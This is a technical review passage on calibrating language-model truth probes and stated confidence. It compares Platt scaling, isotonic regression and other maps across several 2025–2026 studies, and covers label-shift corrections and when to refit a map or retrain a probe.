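According to sampling theory, Platt scaling should work better than isotonic regression with about 100 calibration labels, unless a sigmoid fits the scores badly. Mishra and colleagues compared the two methods on truth probes in their medical study, using calibration sets of about that size.

### A medical probe in four writing styles

Mishra and colleagues trained their probes on textbook prose, using four open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B). The 100 held-out questions gave 200 claims in each of four styles. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on half of the held-out set and measured ECE with ten equal-width bins on the other half. The table shows averages over the four models.

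| Writing style | Raw ECE | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook prose | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patients' questions | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical notes | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Colloquial text | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Platt scaling removed 60% of the average error and isotonic regression 31%. Mishra and colleagues think isotonic regression probably overfitted because it had so few labels, but the results by style cast doubt on this. Every style had the same number of calibration claims, so overfitting should have harmed isotonic regression about equally in all four. Yet the two methods have nearly the same error on textbook prose, while on patients' questions isotonic regression improves only a little on the raw probabilities. The errors are also too large for overfitting to explain. With 100 labels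 and evenly spread probabilities, sampling noise would typically give isotonic regression an error of about 0.10, a third of its 0.318 error on patients' questions.

The researchers may instead have fitted the maps only on textbook claims. They write that they split the textbook held-out set in two, fitted the maps on one half and ran the same protocol for all four styles. They don't specify whether this meant fitting a separate map for each style or using one textbook map for all of them.

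A map fitted to the textbook claims would give wrong probabilities for the other styles, because the raw scores shift so much. The accuracy and F1 score in each condition imply that, at a cutoff of 0.5, the Llama-3-8B probe accepted 100 of the 200 textbook claims, of which 74 were correct. It accepted 149 of the 200 clinical notes, of which only 84, or 56%, were correct. The textbook map would still give those accepted notes an average probability of roughly 0.74. The Gemma-3-4B probe shifted the other way, accepting 93 claims in textbook prose but only 15 in clinical notes. A map fitted to the clinical notes would correct for most of such a shift, which Platt scaling would do through the constant B.

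A shift between the calibration claims and the test claims would harm isotonic regression more than Platt scaling, because isotonic regression gives more extreme probabilities, especially for scores outside the calibration range. For the question about p-values, Platt scaling changed the raw probabilities of 1.000 and 0.003 to the less extreme values of 0.795 and 0.249. If the calibration maps were fitted to textbook claims, the study is weak evidence about how many labels isotonic regression needs, but better evidence that Platt scaling harms calibration less on claims unlike those in the calibration set.

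The best cutoffs on the raw probability were no more stable for the other models than for Llama-3-8B. Mishra and colleagues chose each cutoff to maximise the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. For Gemma-2-2B, the best cutoff was 0.98 in textbook prose, 1.00 in patients' questions, 0.49 in clinical notes and 0.00 in colloquial text. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cutoffs were 0.90, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.09, in the same order. A cutoff of 0.00 or 1.00 means that nearly all the raw probabilities in that condition are at one end of the scale. Moving the cutoff can correct a shifted scale but can't make up for weak ranking. Accuracy rose by at most 9 percentage points over a cutoff of 0.5, even though the researchers picked the cutoffs on the test claims themselves, which overstates the gain.

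After Platt scaling, only one of the 16 combinations of model and style, Gemma-2-2B on textbook prose, had an ECE below 0.05 (0.048). Mishra and colleagues describe 0.05 as the usual mark of good calibration, but it is too strict for a test set of about 100 claims, because even a perfectly calibrated map would miss it about half the time or more. The expected ECE of such a map would be about 0.09 if Platt scaling's outputs ran evenly from 0.25 to 0.80, filling about six bins, and about 0.05 if they clustered at those two values. The textbook averages of 0.086 and 0.094 are therefore compatible with good calibration. The other styles probably have some real error left, since Platt scaling's averages there are 0.135 to 0.166.

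A low ECE would not have shown that the probabilities were useful either, because half the claims are correct by design, so a constant output of 0.5 would also have a low ECE. Mishra and colleagues judge the calibrated probabilities only by ECE, so it is unclear how much these probabilities improve on a constant 0.5.

### Probes beside scores from the model's output

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports Brier scores. The researchers studied how to combine human and AI judgements on tasks such as recognising deception or unsafe plans, which requires estimating how likely the model's answer is to be right. They trained two probes, one linear and one a multilayer perceptron (MLP), on an activation from the middle layer of Qwen3.5-9B at the last token of its answer. They compared both probes with four scores that need only the model's output.

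| Score | ECE, raw | ECE, Platt | Brier, raw | Brier, Platt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.141 | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.184 |
| MLP probe | 0.125 | 0.039 | 0.202 | 0.196 |
| Agreement among sampled answers | 0.130 | 0.037 | 0.222 | 0.197 |
| Entropy of the sampled answers | 0.629 | 0.025 | 0.663 | 0.189 |
| Stated confidence | 0.221 | 0.020 | 0.235 | 0.198 |
| "Computed confidence" | 0.250 | 0.016 | 0.255 | 0.187 |

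Platt scaling improved all six scores on both measures, and entropy improved the most. Entropy is high when the sampled answers disagree, so higher entropy should mean lower confidence. A Platt map with a negative slope can make this conversion.

After Platt scaling, the linear probe had the highest ECE of the six but also the lowest Brier score. It apparently separated right answers from wrong ones well enough to outweigh its remaining miscalibration. Someone choosing by ECE would have picked computed confidence instead. But the Brier scores after calibration are close together, and Shi and colleagues give no confidence intervals for them, so the order might well differ on another test set.

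These figures pool several datasets, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. For output-based scores from commercial models, a map fitted on pooled training data reduced the pooled ECE to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the ECE within single datasets stayed between 0.14 and 0.18. Shi and colleagues point out that a user with only one kind of task faces the single-dataset error.

Some of the difference is noise, because each dataset has fewer claims than the pool. The researchers also fine-tuned a confidence estimator, whose ECE was 0.093 when pooled and 0.171 within datasets. They tested it on 536 questions from seven datasets, or about 77 each. With 15 bins, a perfectly calibrated score could have an expected ECE of up to about 0.14 on 77 questions.

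Calibrated probabilities did not reliably show when to trust the model, either. Shi and colleagues used the linear probe's Platt-scaled probability as the model's confidence, then took the answer of either the model or a panel of three people, whichever was more confident. This combination was more accurate than both the model and the panel on only two of seven datasets. They had no calibrated probe scores for an eighth dataset because none of the training answers had the format it required.

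### Calibration on unseen words

Calibrating a score is harder for new topics than for familiar ones. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured this difference for activation oracles in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model*. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Its scores are not probe scores, but they need calibration for the same reason. In the experiment, each of 20 copies of a model had learned to hint at one secret word without naming it, and the oracle had to identify the word from the activations.

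The researchers collected 6,000 answers per method from each of four oracles, 300 for each secret word. Three of the confidence scores cover the range of quality: the probability the oracle gives its own answer, the number from 0 to 100 it writes when asked how confident it is, and the probability of its choice when it must pick from the 20 candidate words, called forced choice. The researchers fitted each calibration map on half the data and tested it on the other half, either splitting the answers at random or putting ten of the words in each half. The table gives the average ECE over the four oracles.

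| Score and split | AUROC | Raw | Temperature | Platt | Isotonic | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, random split | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Answer probability, unseen words | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Written number, random split | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Written number, unseen words | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
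| Forced choice, random split | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Forced choice, unseen words | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The AUROC values are computed over all the answers together. On the random split, Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration all brought the ECE close to zero, even for the written number, which is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Torrielli and colleagues explain that the map is fitted to the labels, so it can reach a low ECE with an uninformative score just by learning how often the oracle is right.

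Torrielli and colleagues describe this as true of all four methods, but temperature scaling is an exception in their own tables. The Gemma-2-9B oracle output "100" on nearly every sample and was right 22% of the time. On the random split, Platt scaling reduced the ECE to 0.013, while temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.455. Even a very large T would have lowered the outputs only to 0.5, leaving an ECE of nearly 0.3. The reported ECE implies outputs of about 0.67, which suggests that the software stopped at an upper limit on T.

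Results were worse on unseen words because some words are much harder to recover than others. With one method, the Qwen3-8B oracle named "moon" correctly in 83% of attempts and "rock" in 12%. The ten calibration words therefore had a different average accuracy from the ten test words. For the written number on that oracle, this difference accounts for essentially all of the calibration error. Accuracy was about 52% on the calibration words and 30% on the test words, a gap of 22 percentage points, and the ECE after Platt scaling was 0.219. Forced choice on the same oracle had an ECE of only 0.040, probably because its score reflected how hard each word was, so the calibration map depended less on the base rate.

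Torrielli and colleagues made only one split of 20 words, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Even so, the choice between Platt scaling, isotonic regression and beta calibration changed the average error by at most 0.01, while moving to unseen words added between 0.03 and 0.12. The random half contained about 3,000 labelled answers, enough for isotonic regression to do as well as the other two methods. For a truth probe, a fact or topic corresponds to the secret word. A researcher who splits claims at random will measure an error similar to those for the random split, and may then use the probe on claims where the error is several times as large.

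### CalArena

Much larger comparisons exist outside language models. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of calibration methods on nearly 2,000 sets of predictions, each made by one trained model on one dataset. Of these, 1,159 are for two-class problems, like true versus false. The datasets contain either tabular data or images.

They rank the methods by Post-Hoc Improvement, which is

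Brier score before calibration − Brier score after calibration

on the test set. A positive value means that the map helped. The measure works because a calibration map can't add any information about which cases are positive, so if the expected Brier score falls, miscalibration must have fallen. If the map throws information away, for example by merging scores, the Brier score rises and the method loses by it. In the 100-claim example, Post-Hoc Improvement is 0.146 for Platt scaling and 0.079 for temperature scaling. For giving every claim the base rate, it is only 0.02.

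Berta and colleagues combine results across experiments using each method's win rate, which is the share of competing methods it beats on a given experiment. They count the uncalibrated model as one of the competitors.

| Two-class benchmark | Experiments | Datasets | Win rate, uncalibrated | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models on tables | 832 | 104 | About 0.5 | Spline, quadratic and beta, up to about 0.6 |
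| Recent models on tables | 314 | 30 | Below 0.5 | The same three, above 0.7 |
| Image models | 13 | 3 | Below 0.2 | Platt scaling on logits, above 0.8 |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration ranked highest. All three apply a sigmoid to a simple function of the log-probabilities. Spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve and penalises sharp bends, ranked fourth. Platt scaling on probabilities did much worse than Platt scaling on logits, and it made the predictions of the older models for tabular data worse. This fits the theoretical objection that a sigmoid of a probability cannot leave good probabilities unchanged.

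Plain isotonic regression performed worse than its centred form, which joins the flat blocks of the fit with sloping lines. Berta and colleagues conclude that smooth calibration maps perform better than stepped ones. Methods that sort scores into bins ranked well by ECE but often made the Brier score worse, so choosing by ECE alone would have favoured some of the weaker methods.

Flexible maps did well when they had suitable constraints. On the older tabular models, the researchers used CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, as a calibration map. Limiting the trees to a depth of three improved the map, as did requiring that its output never fall as the score rises. Combining the two constraints worked best. Isotonic regression already has the second constraint, but it does not discourage abrupt steps.

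Win rates count a tiny improvement the same as a large one. Berta and colleagues chose each table model's settings on the same cases they later used to fit the calibration maps. This may have made the scores on those cases look slightly too good, as choosing a probe's layer on the calibration claims would, but it applies to every method alike.

### Twenty-one classifiers on tables

Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, judged Platt scaling less favourably. They tested 21 classifiers, from naive Bayes and support vector machines to recent neural networks, on two-class problems from TabArena, a collection that CalArena also uses. They split the data for each problem into four fifths for training and one fifth for testing, and took a calibration set out of the training part.

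| Method | Average change in log loss | Runs where log loss improved | Average change in Brier score | Runs where Brier score improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% | −4.1% | 54.2% |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% | −3.9% | 57.5% |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% | Improved | Not stated |
| Isotonic regression | Slightly worse | Not stated | −3.7% | 52.5% |

Platt scaling lowered log loss by nearly 10% on average but helped in only half of the runs, probably because a few badly calibrated classifiers improved a lot while many well calibrated ones got slightly worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that calibration generally lowered log loss for linear discriminant analysis but raised it for CatBoost, one of the strongest classifiers in the study. Linear discriminant analysis is more similar to a truth probe than CatBoost is, since it is the corrected form of the difference-of-means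 probe.

Isotonic regression improved the Brier score on average but slightly worsened log loss, probably because of its outputs at or near 0 and 1.

The study cannot fully separate the effect of calibration from that of a smaller training set, because the uncalibrated classifiers were trained on all the training data, while the calibrated ones had some of it held out for calibration. Manokhin and Grønhaug acknowledge this, and their AUROC results suggest that it mattered. Platt scaling with a positive slope can't change AUROC, but AUROC still fell slightly on average, probably because the underlying classifier had less training data. Calibrating an existing probe with new labels doesn't reduce its training data, so the study's figures may understate the benefit for that probe. A researcher who has to take calibration labels out of the training set faces the same trade-off as in the study.

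### Where the two benchmarks disagree

The two benchmarks differ most on Venn–Abers prediction. Manokhin and Grønhaug recommend it, along with beta calibration. In CalArena, Venn–Abers barely improved on the uncalibrated models on tabular data, although it ranked fourth on images. The benchmarks share some datasets, so the choice of data is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement.

Much of the disagreement comes from the use of different measures. Manokhin and Grønhaug rank methods by the average change in log loss, which a few very bad predictions can dominate. Venn–Abers prediction, when merged into a single probability, never gives 0 or 1, so it avoids the worst losses. They report that it had fewer extreme failures than the other methods. CalArena counts wins on the Brier score, so rare extreme errors matter much less. Manokhin and Grønhaug's own results are also modest by that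 standard, with Venn–Abers improving the Brier score in only 54% of runs.

Manokhin and Grønhaug also left out quadratic scaling and spline calibration, two of the strongest methods in CalArena. Their classifiers included naive Bayes and nearest neighbours, which did worse before calibration than a constant prediction. Nearest neighbours sometimes gave the correct class a probability of 0, and almost any map that moves such outputs away from 0 will cut log loss sharply.

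A simpler explanation for the gap between their results for Platt scaling may be that the two studies gave it different inputs. CalArena shows that the method's rank depends heavily on whether its input is a logit or a probability. If the other study fitted it to probabilities, that would explain why it did no better than chance there.

In both benchmarks, beta calibration did well and plain isotonic regression did not. In both, calibration also did little for models whose probabilities were already good.

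Neither benchmark tests probes on language-model activations, and Berta and colleagues list language models among the areas still to explore. The closest case in their collection is ordinary logistic regression on tabular data, usually with far fewer inputs than the thousands in an activation. The image models may be a better guide in one respect, because they were badly calibrated to begin with, as many probes are. Platt scaling on logits ranked first for those models, but in only 13 experiments. Another benchmark, *Choosing Training-Time Calibration Objectives for Frozen Foundation-Model Features*, does use linear probes, but on activations from image models. It compares ways of training the probe for good calibration, finds no training loss that is best for every family of models, and treats temperature scaling as an alternative that takes little compute but is limited.

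### A rule for choosing

The comparisons suggest choosing the calibration claims before the method, because unseen words did more harm in the oracle study than any difference between the three best methods. If the probe will be used on several styles, each needs some labelled claims of its own. When there are too few to fit a separate map for each style, one option is to share the slope A and fit a separate constant B for each, which adds only one parameter per additional style.

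The choice between Platt scaling and isotonic regression depends on how many independent facts the calibration set contains and on the shape of the plot of observed log-odds against the logit.

| Facts for calibration | Straight line, or shape unclear | Clear bend | Clear plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | Platt with softened targets | Platt with softened targets | Platt with softened targets |
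| 50 to 300 | Platt | Platt, unless held-out log loss clearly favours beta or quadratic | Platt, unless held-out log loss clearly favours Venn–Abers |
| 300 to 1,000 | Platt | Beta or quadratic | Venn–Abers, checked against Platt |
| Over 1,000 | Platt | Beta or quadratic, checked against centred isotonic | Venn–Abers, or isotonic with dummy claims |

"Platt" here means Platt scaling on logits. The boundaries are a judgement based on the sampling theory, the old 1,000-case rule and the two benchmarks, and nobody has tested them on probes. They are also approximate, because the worse the sigmoid fits, the fewer facts are needed to justify a more flexible map.

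The table leaves out temperature scaling and plain isotonic regression because alternatives did better in both benchmarks. Temperature scaling also has only one fewer parameter than Platt scaling and needs scores with the right zero point.

Some probes need no calibration map, and the researcher can keep the raw probabilities if they do as well as any fitted map in the held-out comparison.

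## Using the probabilities on new claims and beside stated confidence

Applying any calibration map to new claims assumes that the share of true claims at each probe logit is the same as in the calibration set. The new claims may still have a larger or smaller proportion of high logits.

This assumption can fail in two ways. In the first, only the base rate changes, and true and false claims each keep their old distribution of scores. A simple formula then corrects the probabilities exactly. In the second, the scores themselves shift or the probe no longer ranks the new claims well, so knowing the new base rate is not enough to correct the probabilities.

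### Correcting for a new base rate

Statisticians call the first case label shift. It is a familiar problem in banking, where a lender may know roughly what share of borrowers will default but not which ones. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, gives the standard correction, which is simplest in terms of odds. If π is the share of true claims in the calibration set and q is the share among the new claims, then

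new odds = old odds × [q/(1 − q)] / [π/(1 − π)]

This follows from Bayes' rule, because label shift leaves the ratio of the two score densities unchanged. On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every claim. If the share of true claims rises from 50% to 90%, the constant is ln 9, or 2.197, so a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.9, 0.8 becomes 0.97 and 0.2 becomes 0.69. With Platt scaling, the user only has to add the constant to B.

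Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, stress that the correction for a new base rate assumes calibrated probabilities. Existing errors carry over into the corrected probabilities. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that an error keeps its size in log-odds but can grow or shrink as a probability. Suppose a calibration map gives 0.98 where the correct value is 0.95, and the base rate then falls from 50% to 10%. The correction turns these values into 0.84 and 0.68, so the error grows from 3 percentage points to 17.

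If the new base rate q is unknown, the user can estimate it from unlabelled claims with a method that Alexandari and colleagues credit to Saerens and colleagues. The user corrects the probabilities with a guess at q, takes their average as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing. In the 100-claim example, 55% of the calibration claims were true, and the map gave 0.20 at a logit of 1 and 0.90 at a logit of 7. If only 20% of the new claims are true and label shift holds, about 25% of them will have a logit of 7. The uncorrected probabilities then average 0.38. Correcting with 0.38 as the guess lowers the average to 0.29, and the estimates settle at 0.20, with corrected probabilities of 0.05 at a logit of 1 and 0.65 at a logit of 7.

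### When the correction does harm

The correction can make good probabilities worse, because the base rate can change without label shift. Tasche emphasises that many different adjustments match the same base rate. In the example, multiplying both original probabilities by 0.53 gives 0.11 and 0.48, which also average 0.20. Under label shift, AUROC stays at 0.85, but if the multiplied probabilities were correct, it would have fallen to 0.72. Tasche therefore treats an unchanged AUROC as a necessary but not sufficient condition for label shift.

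A probe's probabilities can stay calibrated on a new dataset without correction. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression probe to predict whether a reasoning model's answer is correct, using the activation between the chain of thought and the answer. They trained it on 10,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia test on which Qwen3-14B was right 73% of the time. When they applied the probe unchanged to EntityQuestions, where the same model was right only 27% of the time, its ECE stayed at 0.014.

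The average probability must therefore have fallen to about 0.27 without a base-rate correction, because the probe gave lower scores to the harder questions. The base-rate formula would have subtracted another 2.0 from every logit and turned a correct 0.50 into 0.12. But the small error was partly luck. Among 40 probe settings that did almost equally well on TriviaQA validation data, the worst had an ECE of 0.079 on EntityQuestions.

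The same probe was poorly calibrated on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, with an ECE of 0.398, although its AUROC was still 0.864. Xi and colleagues attribute this to the rise in accuracy from 73% to 94%, but a change of base rate alone cannot explain it. Under label shift, a larger share of correct answers would have raised the average probability, whereas the probe's scores fell. Only about 6% of the answers were wrong, so nearly all the error must come from probabilities that were too low, and the average probability must lie between 0.55 and 0.66.

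*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for predicting coronary artery disease. Of the patients used to develop the model, 31% had the disease, compared with 44% of those used to test it in Innsbruck. The base-rate formula would have raised every predicted risk, but the predictions were already too high, so the formula would have made them worse.

If the user knows the new base rate, they can compare it with the average calibrated probability on the new claims without any labels. If the two agree, the base rate gives no reason to correct the probabilities. If they differ, the user can apply the formula and check whether the corrected probabilities average to the known base rate. If the average still differs, label shift is not the explanation. Passing this check does not prove that the probabilities are right, so the user still needs some fresh labels.

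### Checking a few fresh claims

Suppose a researcher randomly draws 50 new claims with a calibrated probability of 0.80, each about a different fact, and labels them. If the map is right, about 40 should be true, with a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 2.8. Instead, 33 are true. This frequency of 0.66 is about 2.5 standard errors below 0.80. If the map were right, a result this low would occur by chance 1.4% of the time, so the map is probably over-confident on these claims.

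Even when claims have different probabilities, the expected number of true claims is the sum of those probabilities, and its standard deviation is the square root of the sum of p(1 − p). A random sample of all new claims tests whether the probabilities are right on average, while a sample of claims with scores near a decision threshold tests the probabilities that matter most.

Passing the check with 50 claims is weak evidence. If the true frequency were 0.70 instead of 0.80, the count would fall more than two standard errors below the expected count in only about 43% of samples. With 200 claims, this would happen in about 90% of samples.

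Errors can also cancel in the average. If 45 of 50 history claims and 35 of 50 chemistry claims with a probability of 0.80 are true, the overall frequency is 0.80, but the map is off by 10 percentage points on each topic. The researcher should repeat the check for every topic and writing style that matters, since Mishra and colleagues found that the best cutoff changed with writing style, and Torrielli and colleagues found larger errors on unseen words. With 20 topics, one is likely to miss by two standard errors by chance, so if only one topic does, the researcher should label more of its claims before fitting a new map.

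*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) shows how much an average can hide. Cao used classifiers that read a coding agent's unfinished run and predict whether it will succeed or fail. The classifiers were calibrated with Platt scaling, trained on nine agents and tested on a tenth, with each of the ten agents serving as the test agent once. A prediction counted only after its probability passed 0.95.

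Predictions of success were too confident by only 0.019 on average across the agents, but by 0.186 for GPT-5-mini. Cao then applied the base-rate formula with each agent's actual success rate, which a user would not normally know. The average gap for predictions of failure fell from 0.106 to 0.042. GPT-5-mini's gap for predictions of success fell only to 0.142, and Claude Opus 4.6's gap for predictions of failure hardly changed from about 0.11.

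These large errors persisted when Cao changed the training agents and the tasks, but most agents did not have them. Some over-confidence may come from acting the first time a probability passes 0.95, because the score is more likely to be too high by chance at that moment. That would not explain why GPT-5-mini's gap was so much larger than the average.

### Refitting the constant, the map or the probe

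If the fresh labels reveal an error, the smallest repair is to keep the map's shape and refit its constant. Let z be the log-odds of the calibrated probability. The researcher finds the number c for which the outputs sigmoid(z + c) add up to the number of true claims. For the 50 claims at 0.80,

c = ln(0.66/0.34) − ln(0.80/0.20) = −0.72

The correction moves a claim from 0.95 to 0.90. The standard error of c is 0.30, so the corrected value could plausibly be from 0.84 to 0.94. Unlike the base-rate formula, this correction does not assume label shift. It also works when the scores have moved up or down by a constant amount, so it might have fixed much of the error on MATH-500, where the ranking was preserved.

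Refitting only the constant is enough when all the log-odds are off by about the same amount. When high probabilities are too high and low ones too low, the slope has changed too, and both A and B need refitting. This requires fresh labels across the range of scores, because the slope can't be estimated from the 50 claims at 0.80. In the Innsbruck data, the slope was 0.63 where 1 is ideal, so the risks were too extreme as well as too high. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 positive and 200 negative cases for drawing a full calibration curve. With fewer, they consider it defensible to check only the constant and slope.

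A sequence of tests can help decide between the repairs. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, start by comparing the unchanged model with the most flexible update and accept the simplest version that the data do not reject. For a Platt map, the procedure becomes:

1. Refit A and B on the fresh claims. Take twice the drop in total log loss from the unchanged map. If it is below 5.99, keep the old map.
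2. Otherwise, refit only the constant, and take twice the difference in total log loss between this fit and the two-parameter fit. If it is below 3.84, use the new constant with the old slope.
3. Otherwise, use the new A and B.

The cutoffs are the 5% points of chi-squared distributions with two and one degrees of freedom. Suppose the old map gives 50 new claims a probability of 0.20 and another 50 a probability of 0.90, and that 20 of the first group and 45 of the second are true. The first statistic is 10.5, which is above its cutoff, so the old map fails. The second is 2.7, which is below its cutoff, so the procedure changes only the constant, and the outputs become 0.35 and 0.95. These still differ from the actual frequencies of 0.40 and 0.90, but 100 labels are too few to justify changing the slope as well.

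Retraining the probe is a last resort for when AUROC on the fresh claims is much lower than before, or when the refitted slope is close to zero or negative. A calibration map cannot recover a ranking that the scores don't contain. Before retraining, the researcher should rule out a change in the prompt, layer or token position. A retrained probe needs a new calibration map and a new test.

With few new labels, retraining a whole model can do worse than refitting one or two parameters. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, updated a model of survival after lung transplants every quarter, using about 456 patients and 60 deaths each time. Never updating gave a Brier score of 0.118. Refitting the constant, alone or with the slope, lowered it to 0.113. Refitting all 15 parameters gave 0.118 and reduced AUROC from 0.603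 to 0.570. The full refit matched the smaller updates only when each update used eight quarters of data, or about 3,650 patients. A probe has thousands of weights, so retraining it on a few hundred claims is even riskier.

| Result on fresh claims | Repair |
|---|---|
| Frequencies match, overall and by topic | None |
| Log-odds all off by a similar amount, AUROC unchanged | Refit the constant |
| Probabilities too extreme or too moderate, AUROC unchanged | Refit A and B |
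| One topic wrong, others right | Separate constant for that topic, after labelling more of it |
| AUROC much lower, or slope near zero | Retrain the probe |

### Comparing a probe with stated confidence

Stated confidence, the number a language model writes when asked how sure it is, needs no access to activations, so a probe is worth training only if it improves on that number. Comparing the two fairly requires probabilities of the same event. If a model calls a claim false and writes "90", its stated probability is 0.90 that the verdict is correct, and therefore 0.10 that the claim is true. A probe trained on whether claims are true should be compared with the 0.10.

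A comparison of the probe's probability with the model's stated confidence should also use only answers that have both, because models sometimes omit their confidence or write it in an unreadable form. On NQ-open, a set of real search questions, Qwen3-14B gave a usable number for only 72% of its answers, while the probe scored all of them. The other 28% may well be easier or harder than average, so including them in the probe's results alone could bias the comparison.

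The main comparison between the probe and stated confidence should be the paired difference in Brier score, with a standard error computed over facts, as when comparing two calibration maps. If a false claim has a probe probability of 0.3 and a stated probability of 0.9, the difference in squared error is 0.09 − 0.81 = −0.72, which favours the probe.

Xi and colleagues made the comparison on four sets of 1,000 questions, with ten answers per question. The last column of the table gives the Brier score from always predicting the model's accuracy on each set.

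| Qwen3-14B | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | Brier, stated | Brier, probe | Brier, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.184 | 0.081 | 0.198 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.267 | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.455 | 0.097 | 0.196 |
| NQ-open | 0.440 | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.416 | 0.177 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | 0.066 | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.532 | 0.076 | 0.062 |

The probe did much better than stated confidence on all four sets. The same was true for a second model, Ministral-3-8B, whose ECE on TriviaQA was 0.247 for stated confidence and 0.023 for the probe. But on SimpleQA, Qwen3-14B's probe had a worse Brier score than a constant prediction, despite an ECE of only 0.075. The model was right only 6.6% of the time, and the probe separated its few correct answers poorly from the wrong ones.

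The probe's advantage was smaller on multiple-choice questions. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, ECE was 0.085 for stated confidence and 0.030 for the probe. On MATH-500, stated confidence had a much lower ECE than the probe, at 0.045 against 0.398. Stated confidence was uniformly high on this test, and the model's accuracy was also high. The Brier score for stated confidence was 0.052, about what a constant prediction would achieve.

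Whether to calibrate the model's stated confidence as well as the probe's scores depends on the purpose of the comparison. Comparing the calibrated probe with stated confidence as written shows which number a user can take at face value. Comparing how much information each signal contains about correctness requires fitting a calibration map to each one, using the same labelled claims. Otherwise the probe has an unfair advantage, because it has already learned from thousands of labels.

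Xi and colleagues also calibrated stated confidence on TriviaQA and applied the same maps to the other three sets. The last two columns are averages over those three sets.

| Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | Brier, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, raw | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.542 | 0.468 |
| Stated, Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.131 | 0.294 | 0.245 |
| Stated, isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.274 | 0.236 |
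| Probe | 0.015 | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.117 |

On TriviaQA, isotonic regression removed the probe's entire advantage over stated confidence in ECE. The probe still had a much better Brier score because it ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.948 against 0.825. The large difference in raw ECE is weak evidence of which signal is more informative. On the other sets, the probe's calibration degraded much less, which is the stronger argument for using it.

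### Calibrating stated confidence alone

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, applied temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the stated confidence of eleven open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Shen tested the models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers reflect common misconceptions, and fitted each method on 200 calibration questions per model and test.

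For a one-billion-parameter Gemma model on the science questions, ECE fell from 0.687 to 0.262 with temperature scaling, 0.030 with Platt scaling and 0.028 with isotonic regression. Temperature scaling did badly because it cannot move a confidence across 0.5. Shen derives a lower bound from this limit. If every stated confidence is above 0.5 and accuracy is below 0.5, ECE after temperature scaling must exceed 0.5 minus the accuracy. The smallest Qwen model was right 22.4% of the time on TruthfulQA, which gives a bound of 0.276, and its measured ECE was 0.283. Eight of the 22 combinations of model and test came within about a percentage point of their bounds.

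Shen's results include exceptions to the paper's claim that Platt scaling and isotonic regression improved calibration in every case. For example, the largest Qwen model was already well calibrated on the science questions, and Platt scaling raised its ECE from 0.023 to 0.033.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right, even when ECE was low. Its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66, which was often no better than chance. Median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model and test. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher and so closer to their stated confidence, which hardly changed with model size.

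Shen also asked when a model may answer without human review. The procedure picks a confidence threshold and computes an upper limit on the error rate above it, using the same Clopper–Pearson method used for the error bars in a reliability diagram. The procedure would work equally well for a probe. If 50 calibration answers above a threshold fixed in advance contain no errors, the true error rate is below 5.8% with 95% confidence. If the user picked the threshold from 20 candidates, the limit rises to 11.3%, because each candidate is another chance to see few errors by luck.

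Only three of the 22 combinations qualified for any unreviewed answers under a 20% error limit, and none did under a 10% limit. The guarantee also assumes that new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. When Shen applied thresholds from the science questions to TruthfulQA without calibrating the confidences, all five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1 to 31 percentage points.

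### What a calibrated probe measures

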